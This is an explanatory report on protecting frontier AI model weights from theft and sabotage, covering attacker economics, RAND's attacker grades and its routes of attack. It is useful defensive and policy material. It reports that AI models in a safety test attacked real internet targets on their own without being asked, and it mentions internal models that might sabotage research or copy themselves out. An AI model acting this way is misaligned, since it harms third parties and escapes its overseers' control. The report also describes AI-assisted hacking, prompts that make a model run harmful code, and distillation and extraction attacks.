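# Theft and sabotage at frontier AI developers: how the threat grows with model value, and what defense costs

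## What a frontier developer has to protect

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are at or near the most capable of their time. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power and finances, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta's Superintelligence Labs as the largest. The models these companies produce are expensive, but each is a set of files that would fit on a few portable hard drives. Security means keeping thieves from copying those files and keeping saboteurs from damaging them or the data, code, chips and buildings they depend on.

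The files contain the model's weights, which are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine what it can do. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, published a report on the theft of weights (2024), which is the source of the five-level security scale now in common use.

### How training produces weights

Today's leading models are neural networks, layers of simple computing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Every connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The further a weight is from zero, the more one unit affects the next unit's result. The developer sets the weights through training rather than by hand, starting from more or less arbitrary values and adjusting them one example at a time. The developer runs each example through the network (for a language model,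 a passage of text whose next word the network has to predict), measures how far off the output was, and uses an algorithm to shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

One round of this achieves very little, so training takes an enormous number of rounds. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which a model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model further with selected examples and with rewards for good answers.

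The data, the electricity, the abandoned experiments and the engineers' judgment affect the finished model only through the final values of its weights, so a single set of files can contain the result of the whole project. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. RAND put the frontier models of 2024 in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. To use the files, a thief also needs the model's architecture (its layers and how they connect), but RAND points out that the thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

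### The cost of a model and the cost of a copy

Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to figures RAND took from Stanford University's AI Index. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's estimates and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

Even an up-to-date figure for the final training run leaves out most of the development cost, because developers first have to find methods that work. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and basic research. At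 MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, the final runs took about 23 and 12 percent of this spending, respectively. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins, but final runs made up less than half of the spending at each.

The sums have grown since. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports used in Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates, based on that filing, that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of its models in the first half of 2026 alone.

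A thief pays none of this. Copying the files takes storage and bandwidth, and after that the thief pays only for computing. In 2024 RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Four tokens make about three words, so that is about two-thirds of a cent per thousand words (RAND gives the figure as a price "per word", evidently an error by a factor of a thousand). At that rate, the $78 million reported for GPT-4's training would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

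Although each word costs little to generate, serving a model to many customers is expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026. Someone who stole Claude to compete with Anthropic would face similar costs and would have to find the chips. For a government or criminal group that wanted a modest number of copies for its own use, computing would be a minor expense.

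### Ideas, data, code, chips and answers

Weights are the most concentrated asset, but a rival could gain nearly as much from knowing how the developer made them. Algorithmic insights are the research ideas, methods and code that let a developer train a better model for the same money. If most of the spending goes into finding out what works, as Denain and Wu's arithmetic suggests, a competitor who already knows can skip most of it. Insights also stay useful for later models, while a stolen model slowly goes out of date.

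They are also much harder to guard, which RAND gives as a reason for concentrating on weights. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that weights are unusually defensible because nobody can memorize or recite terabytes of numbers. A developer could therefore protect its weights completely and still lose much of its lead through departing staff, rumor and publication.

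Training data matters less than its volume suggests. Developers collect much of it from public sources or buy it from suppliers who can also sell it to others, so RAND considers it less exclusively under a developer's control. Data that a developer makes for itself, such as the examples and ratings it pays people to produce, is an exception. Source code, the programs that train and serve the model, implements many of the algorithmic insights.

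The chips and the buildings that house them also need protection, mainly against sabotage, because a data center is too large to steal. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion up front.

The last thing to protect is the model's answers. A developer sells these, so it can't keep them secret and can only limit who gets them and how many. In distillation, someone trains one model on the answers of another, which transfers part of its ability without needing its weights. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. They also note that distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can help a follower catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier. In a joint advisory, which NSA's *News & Highlights* dates to September 8, 2026, three US agencies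 warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling this the core of those companies' development strategy.

### Where the weights have to be

A model's weights, a few terabytes of data, are harder to guard because they can't stay locked in storage. A chip needs the weights to run the model, and an ordinary chip needs them unencrypted while it computes. The weights therefore have to be present wherever anyone trains, studies or runs the model, and each of those places gives attackers a chance to reach them.

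During training, the weights are spread over thousands of machines, which save snapshots at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. A snapshot from late in the run is almost the finished model. Researchers then load the weights to test them, modify them and train them further. RAND observes that most of this work does not require unrestricted access to the full weights, so a developer could give its staff an interface for using the model without letting them copy it.

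Internal use of finished models has become a large exposure in its own right. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A model that does most of a company's programming runs all day and is connected to the systems its staff use.

Unlike most state secrets, a commercial frontier model cannot be kept on machines with no outside connection, because customers use it over the internet and expect it to be available at any hour. RAND names this as one of the main difficulties in isolating commercial models.

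Customers' requests often go to buildings that the developer does not own. Epoch AI's documentation notes that some developers run mainly on rented computing power. Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes agreements to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a rival developer, by 2029. Tom's Hardware lists four makes of chip in Anthropic's fleet. Each provider brings its own technicians, suppliers and maintenance networks, and each make of chip has its own software with its own flaws, so the developer's security depends on other companies' work. IAPS expects power shortages and slow permits to push many new data centers outside the West,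 where it considers them especially vulnerable.

### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Security engineers try to protect three properties of information. Confidentiality, or secrecy, means that only authorized people can read it. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission. Availability means that the people who need it can use it when they need it.

Theft is an attack on secrecy. It leaves the original in place and working, so a developer may not notice for a long time, or ever. Sabotage is deliberate damage to a model, its training, its data or its site, and it attacks integrity or availability. Slipping false examples into the training data or changing some of the weights attacks integrity, and can go unnoticed just as theft can. Erasing the files or cutting the power to a data center attacks availability, and everybody notices within minutes.

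These aims conflict. Keeping spare copies of the weights in several places protects a developer against a fire or a wiped disk, but each copy is another target for theft. RAND limits its report to the secrecy of weights and treats integrity and availability as important but separate problems. A developer that followed all of the report's recommendations would still have to assess how well it could withstand sabotage.

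Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of data out of the place where its owner keeps it. It is a separate step from breaking in, and for model weights it may be the harder one because the files are so large. Copying out two terabytes takes about four and a half hours over a connection that carries a gigabit per second. At a megabit per second, which might go unnoticed among other traffic, it takes about six months.

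An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, after growing about 170 percent in a year, Financial Express reports. Presumably only some of them can reach the weights, but a company growing that fast has had little time to get to know most of its staff. Anthropic warned investors that people might seek jobs under a false identity to obtain proprietary information, and that outsiders might pressure its employees to share it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

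A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Installing updates promptly is the usual remedy for software flaws, but it doesn't help against a zero-day because no update exists yet. A defender has to assume that some program in the system will fail and design the system so that one failure does not expose the weights.

### Theft and open release

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and RAND says there is no longer any point in securing particular copies of those weights. The argument for protection applies to models whose makers have decided to hold them back.

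Stealing a model's weights has three of the same consequences as publishing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, states that developers cannot recall a model after release. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, adds that people who have the weights can remove the safety features with far less money and skill than training a model takes, and that others may find it difficult to monitor what they do.

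A developer that plans to release a model can test it first and withhold it if the tests go badly. If the model is released, everyone gets it at the same time, including the people who build defenses against its misuse. A thief, by contrast, takes whichever model is worth most, perhaps one that its developer judged too dangerous to publish, and can keep both the model and the theft secret. The thief gains less when comparable models are available for free, and *Beyond the Binary* describes open models as rapidly closing the gap with closed ones.

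A developer whose model weights are stolen loses their secrecy and also can't see how people use the stolen copy. The UK AI Security Institute explains that a company with closed weights can put content filters around a model and fully control access to it. The company can also watch for abuse. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group in September 2025 that was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. Anthropic could detect this because the hackers were using its service. If they had been running a stolen copy on their own chips, the company would have had no requests to inspect and no account to close.

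## Why the threat grows with the value of a model

Breaking into a frontier developer takes skilled people, tools and time, and it may fail. An attacker who weighs the effort and risk against the likely gain will target only models valuable enough to justify them. As models become more valuable, they should therefore attract attackers who used to stay away, and those already trying should spend more.

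### The attacker's calculation

Call the chance of success p, the value of the prize to the attacker V, and the cost of the attempt C. An attack pays when

p × V > C

The cost includes expected punishment, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the harm that would follow (prison for a criminal, sanctions or retaliation for a government). Dividing both sides by p shows that theft is worthwhile for the attacker once V is greater than C ÷ p. This threshold is also the average cost per success for an attacker that keeps trying at the same odds.

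Suppose an attempt costs $50 million and has a 10 percent chance of success. Theft is then profitable on average if the model is worth more than $500 million to the thief. If AI tools cut the cost to $10 million, the threshold falls to $100 million. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of real costs.

| Chance of success | Theft pays above this value if an attempt costs $50 million | Theft pays above this value if an attempt costs $10 million |
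|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $500 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $20 million |

A developer faces many attackers, each with a different p, V and C, and as V rises, an attack becomes worthwhile for more of them. Attackers can also try again. Seven independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, have about a 52 percent chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts may not be independent, because a failed one may alert the defender or teach the attacker something.

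What a model can earn is a poor measure of its value to a government. In a position paper on open-weight models, Anthropic writes that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army, for use in drones, and its Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this view. Still, an army that wants a better drone doesn't need the model to earn back its cost. For such a buyer, V is the most it would be willing to spend, and outsiders can only guess at that amount.

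### What a stolen model is worth

The best public figures come from Anthropic, whose initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A thief would get only a small part of that value, because the customers, staff and computing contracts would stay with the company. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) has a half-life of six to 12 months, while the cost to customers of switching suppliers lasts longer. The weights therefore lose value faster than the customer relationships do.

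The thief saves the cost of developing the model, gains time on rivals, can use the model without safeguards, and deprives the owner of its lead.

Development cost is the easiest to estimate. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so a better guide is Tom's Hardware's estimate that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in that half-year. If stolen weights saved a rival a tenth of this, it would save $593 million, which is above the $500 million threshold. The saving depends on the thief, though. A rival developer would still have to learn how to build the next model, and a criminal gang that was never going to train a model would avoid no development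 costs.

A head start is worth more when the market is growing fast. Khaleej Times puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second. A rival that reached the market one quarter sooner by stealing a model, and took a tenth of that revenue, would collect about $1.7 billion and avoid most of the original developer's costs. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion, nearly seven times the $2.38 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for serving customers. Few large companies would knowingly buy from a firm running a stolen Claude, so a thief might gain more by using the model in-house for research, where neither customers nor courts would see it.

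These two parts overlap because a developer that is behind can catch up by spending more or by waiting longer. Adding the full saving in money to the full saving in time would therefore count some of the advantage twice.

The third part of V, use without safeguards, grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic concluded before release that its model Mythos 5 was a meaningful leap in offensive cyber ability, and offered it by invitation only, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's summary of the company's 186-page report. The public version, Fable 5, has the same weights but broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, without any classifiers.

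According to the same summary, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times in July 2026 on several models, with internet access and without their normal safeguards. In ten of the runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nobody had asked the models to attack those targets, so the result is mainly evidence of poor control, but it also shows that the models could take such actions without a human operator. Anthropic considers distilled copies of its models unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards.

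The value of denying a rival its advantage is the hardest part to estimate. A state that steals a rival's best model can study it to learn what the rival can now do, and prepare for that, even if it never uses the model. It could also publish the weights so that nobody could charge much for them.

How much a government will give up to keep a lead in AI is one sign of what that lead is worth. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic in June 2026 to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, ostensibly because of the cyber risk. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The US government was evidently ready to interrupt a leading American company's sales to control who had access to its models.

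### The encryption warning

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". An intelligence service would badly want these discoveries, because cryptography, which scrambles information so that only someone with the key can read it, protects most of what travels over the internet.

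The agencies' publications that day varied in urgency. In the joint statement, they said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In its guidance, the NSA told them to find and remove several older methods, some of them widely used on websites.

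Outsiders can't judge how serious the discoveries are. Anthropic had published highly theoretical results two days earlier, but a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning was about a different discovery and declined to name the companies behind it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal".

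CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves might be able to steal any code-breaking method that an AI company discovers. Such a method could be much easier to steal than weights. Weights are partly protected by the time it takes to copy terabytes of data, but a mathematical argument may take up only a few pages. The method would also be useful to a state that never used it to attack anyone, because the state could repair its own systems before rivals could read its messages.

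Upgrading everyone's encryption would not remove all of the value either, because it would not protect data that adversaries have already copied. The NSA says they are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A thief who stole the model rather than the method might also be able to use it to look for further weaknesses, which gives intelligence services another reason to want the weights.

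### What lowers the cost of an attack

Much of the cost of a serious intrusion has been paying people who can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Models can now do part of that work.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it within eighteen months. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the exercise, and the models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

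Four months later, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results for stronger models. On a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, the strongest closed models finished all 32 steps in six or seven attempts out of ten. On a separate test with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, the most capable closed models achieved the most severe outcome on 20 of them on average. The testers switched off the system-level safeguards to measure maximum ability, so a paying customer would not get the same results, but someone who stole the model might.

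Reports from actual operations support this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained attacks on multiple victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Two Chinese undergraduates ran an automated search for software flaws that found more than a dozen potential zero-days in one month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Some of these may not be real, since models also report flaws that don't exist. Anthropic says it picked the most notable cases, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical, but none of the hacking cases involved its strongest models.

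Defenders also have less time to react. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

It is less clear how much this helps against a frontier developer. The simulated network was weakly defended, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A company with good security has fewer of those. Recruiting an insider or tampering with hardware also involves work that a model can't do from a chat window. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws first.

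Cheaper labor doesn't reduce expected punishment, which is also part of C. Suppose the $50 million in the example consists of $45 million for people and tools and $5 million for expected punishment. If AI cuts the cost of people and tools by 90%, the total falls to $9.5 million, and expected punishment makes up more than half of it. Governments could then substantially raise the cost of an attack by making punishment more likely or more severe.

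For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. The experts ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage as the most important measure they considered. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but those companies don't sell deterrence by governments.

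Deterrence requires knowing whom to punish, and AI may be making attackers harder to identify. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic says this is no longer reliable. If so, AI could lower attackers' expected punishment as well as their labor costs.

### What happens when other routes close

Besides stealing a model's weights, someone can get at its abilities by buying access, opening accounts under false names or distilling the model. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that closing these other routes makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison, according to ai.rud.is. The measures it listed for closing them were tighter checks on customers, limits on arrangements under which it keeps no record of customers' requests, and defenses against distillation.

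The argument fits the formula if V is the value the weights add over the rival's best alternative. Suppose a model is worth $2 billion to a rival, and a distilled copy would provide $1.6 billion of that. Stealing the weights would add only $400 million, which is below the $500 million threshold, so the rival distills. If new defenses reduce the distilled copy's value to $1 billion, stealing the weights would add $1 billion and become profitable, even though the model is still worth $2 billion.

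This argument is based on incentives, and Anthropic's report, as summarized, gives no count of attackers who switched from distillation to stealing weights. Distillation was also still largely open at the time of the report, because the defenses against it covered only Fable 5 and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust". Some people who can no longer distill a model will give up, because stealing weights takes more skill than opening fake accounts. Well-funded developers and the states behind them are the most likely to switch, since they have the means to try.

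Governments can have the same effect when they restrict access. The June 2026 directive cut off businesses and officials in allied countries without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and run open-weight models as a hedge. A country with a capable intelligence service and no such guarantee could also try to steal the model.

### Aging, chips and cheaper substitutes

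All this may well overstate the incentive to steal a model, because a stolen model becomes outdated and needs expensive chips to run, and something nearly as good may be available for little or nothing.

Aging is easiest to see with a decay curve. If a model is worth V₀ on the day of the theft and loses half its value every h months, its value after t months is

V(t) = V₀ × 2^(−t/h)

The table applies this to a model initially worth $2 billion. It uses both ends of PitchBook's range for benchmark leads. That range is an analyst's rule of thumb, not a measurement of what stolen weights are worth. The last column assumes that half of the value never decays.

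| Months after theft | Half-life of 6 months | Half-life of 12 months | Half-life of 6 months, but half the value is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 billion | $2.00 billion | $2.00 billion |
| 6 | $1.00 billion | $1.41 billion | $1.50 billion |
| 12 | $0.50 billion | $1.00 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 24 | $0.13 billion | $0.50 billion | $1.06 billion |
| 36 | $0.03 billion | $0.25 billion | $1.02 billion |

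An attacker who faces a $500 million threshold has no reason to steal this model once it is one to two years old. If the attack costs $10 million instead of $50 million, the model stays worth stealing for between two and a little over four years. Each halving of the attack's cost, C, extends that time by one half-life, so cheap attacks offset much of the protection that aging provides.

Which column applies depends on what the thief wants. A company that hopes to sell the best programming assistant needs to be ahead of its rivals, so a stolen model starts losing value to it as soon as they release something better. A group that wants to find flaws in a hospital's software only needs a model that is good enough for the task. Its copy still works as well after a better model is released elsewhere, though the better model may help the hospital fix the flaws.

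Even that kind of value drops once anyone can download an equally able model for free. The open-weight lag is the time that downloadable models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated it at about three months on average in late 2025, using an index of general ability. With a lag that short, a thief who needs six months to get in and copy the files would gain very little in ordinary tasks from a model that was already on sale.

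The gap looked wider for dangerous abilities. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, it got through the whole simulated network once in ten attempts. It reached the most severe outcome on none of the 41 browser flaws. Opinions differ on how long such a gap lasts. The ai.rud.is summary already rates GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, as capable as Mythos 5. The lag is also measured from a model's release, so a thief who takes a model still in testing, or one its developer has decided to withhold, gains extra months as well.

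Getting enough chips is a minor obstacle for a thief who wants to run a few private copies of a model, but a serious one for a thief who wants to sell a service. Kimi K3, for example, has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 35 of them. In practice an operator would want at least 40, or five standard servers. Renting 40 chips at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $1 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a $50 million operation.

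A thief who ran a thousand such installations to serve customers would need 40,000 chips and about $1 billion a year. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, so a thief almost anywhere else would struggle to find that many chips.

Legal access is the cheapest substitute for theft. Someone who expects to spend $500 million for each successful theft could spend the same amount on a subscription and get a better model every few months, with support. For ordinary office work, the subscription is clearly the better choice. But customers have to accept the developer's filters and monitoring, and avoiding these makes theft worth the cost to some buyers.

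A stolen model loses value as it ages, but this protects a developer least against an attacker who gets in and stays. The attacker spends the most on the first break-in and can then copy each new model as it appears. If a model worth $2 billion comes out every six months and loses half its value in that time, the attacker always has one worth at least $1 billion.

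## Who the attackers are and how they could reach the weights

Few attackers could break into a frontier developer and stay there through several model releases. RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing access they can put into a single operation.

### Five grades of attacker

| Grade and RAND's name for it | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical actor |
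|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, but no access to the target | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million, much less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access | A famous criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee |
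| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including hackers, spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | A foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State powers, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | One of the most capable states, pursuing one of its highest priorities |

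The figures are rough ceilings, so a six-person operation with $300,000 counts as OC3 because it exceeds the OC2 limits. The grades describe operations rather than organizations. A skilled criminal group runs an OC2 operation when it scans the internet for easy victims and an OC3 operation when it spends months on one company. RAND estimates that the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

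OC3 includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled researchers, which is an awkward mixture because a researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a gang but already has a badge and a login. RAND put them together because a robust defense against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same grades for the theft of research ideas.

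Leaving punishment aside, an OC4 operation that spends its full $10 million budget and has a 1 percent chance of success is worthwhile if the model is worth more than $1 billion to the attacker. For an OC5 operation that spends its full $1 billion and has a 50 percent chance of success, the model must be worth more than $2 billion. A government that wants a military lead may value a model at well above that.

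Cheap AI labor may be moving attackers up RAND's scale. RAND defines each grade by comparison with a certain number of skilled people, so a lone hacker using a model that does the work of several colleagues could mount an operation that belongs in OC3. The lone activist in Anthropic's misuse report looks like an example.

### Nine categories of attack

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to a model's weights, in nine categories. It included a route if it found a documented success against a real target, if most of the experts who commented thought the route new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret. A real theft would usually combine several routes.

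Running unauthorized code means making a machine carry out the attacker's commands. The four routes in this category exploit a flaw the victim could have fixed but hasn't, a flaw the software's maker has not fully fixed, a single zero-day, or a large stock of zero-days. The breach of LastPass, a password storage company, began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out. At the expensive end of the range, attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company.

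An attacker who has a valid password or key does not need to exploit a software flaw. Attackers can get these credentials by tricking people, guessing passwords, or finding ones that someone left exposed. They can also use limited access to gain wider access. Lapsus$, a loose group with teenage members, used such techniques to reach sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung.

Attackers can also undermine the access controls themselves, through weak encryption, a deliberate backdoor, a bug in the control software or a stolen secret on which the whole system relies. The export version of a radio encryption standard that police use worldwide had a backdoor from 1995, and the public learned of it only in 2023.

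Attackers can sometimes bypass the controls because someone configured them wrongly, left a weaker login in place or kept another copy of the data somewhere less secure. With weights, that copy might be a training snapshot or a researcher's temporary file. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, 19 times the size of the two-terabyte model described earlier, because an access token covered more than its owner intended.

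Five routes are specific to AI. An attacker can find flaws in the software and hardware that train and run models, plant flaws there, or use a prompt to make a model run harmful code. An attacker can also collect a model's answers and use them to train another model (distillation) or to work out the weights themselves (extraction). In December 2022 a malicious package got into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, and took sensitive data from infected machines. Researchers have extracted one component of the weights of several OpenAI models using ordinary customer access.

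RAND's sixth category is access to data or networks that the defender believed were out of reach. It covers air-gapped networks (those with no connection to the outside), eavesdropping, and side channels, which are signals that equipment gives off by accident, such as sound, radio waves or changes in power use. The CIA used microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of an Egyptian cipher machine. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software that used USB devices to get into air-gapped networks over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. Many experts think side channels are too slow to carry terabytes of weights, but one could carry the short key that decrypts them.

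Physical access is the category with the most routes, at seven. Attackers may reach a machine directly, plant a portable device, target equipment that staff have taken off-site, defeat locks and cameras, or break through a chip's protective hardware. They may also carry out an armed break-in or a military takeover. Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices to record keystrokes at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, the army sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country.

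In a supply chain attack, attackers get in through the equipment and services the victim uses, the outside code it builds into its own, or the contractors who hold its data. The SolarWinds hack affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon. Thieves stole the financial details of 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer, after getting in through its heating and air-conditioning contractor.

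The last category is human intelligence, or spying through people. A spy agency can persuade, bribe, or threaten an employee, or train a candidate to apply for a job. It can also gain financial or legal leverage over the company, or get executives to approve its access. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and Cuba recruited her because she objected to American policy in Central America. RAND points out that recruiters can lie about whom they work for, so an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast may believe he is helping slow it down.

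For research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes in the same nine categories. Six are new, mainly because people can give away an idea in conversation. The list also covers leaks through a company's own AI coding assistants, which may show staff material they have no permission to see.

### How likely each route is to work

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. They rated how feasible each route to the weights was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then showed them draft scores, invited objections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person.

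The scores on the five-point scale are approximate. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND calls the final scores a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It set aside expert views that documented cases contradicted.

Each score is the chance that one operation of a given grade could carry out the attack and would be willing to, given the cost and risk. For example, according to RAND's announcement of the study (2024), an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states would have a more than 80 percent chance.

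RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if much remains to be done, so an 80 percent chance of success does not mean an 80 percent chance of stealing the model. A theft that required four independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, would succeed about 41 percent of the time. An attacker who could switch to another route after a failure would have better odds.

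The experts also had to imagine the same target, an average technology company with only widely available security products. If a route consists of defeating a particular defense, they assumed the company had that defense. Frontier developers are presumably better protected, so the scores probably overstate an attacker's chances against them. But the scores date from 2024, and AI has since made hacking cheaper. The scores are more useful for comparing attackers and routes than for estimating the odds against any real company.

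### Where the experts agreed and where they didn't

The experts differed little on ordinary hacking, which covers the first four categories, and they agreed more about criminals and amateurs than about states. RAND counts eight of the 38 routes as probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. At least some gangs or insiders could presumably use the other 30, so a developer that worries only about foreign governments still has most of its exposure to deal with.

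The experts also generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk that deserves significant effort. An insider can help with routes in many of the categories. In the 2026 study of research ideas, workshop participants consistently treated human intelligence operations as the most serious threat. They thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, since these routes depend mostly on the defender's mistakes.

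*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats the developer's own AI systems as another kind of insider, because a model that pursues unintended aims, or that an attacker has compromised, might sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems. The first draft has no measures specific to such models, though it notes that defenses against states would also protect against much of this threat.

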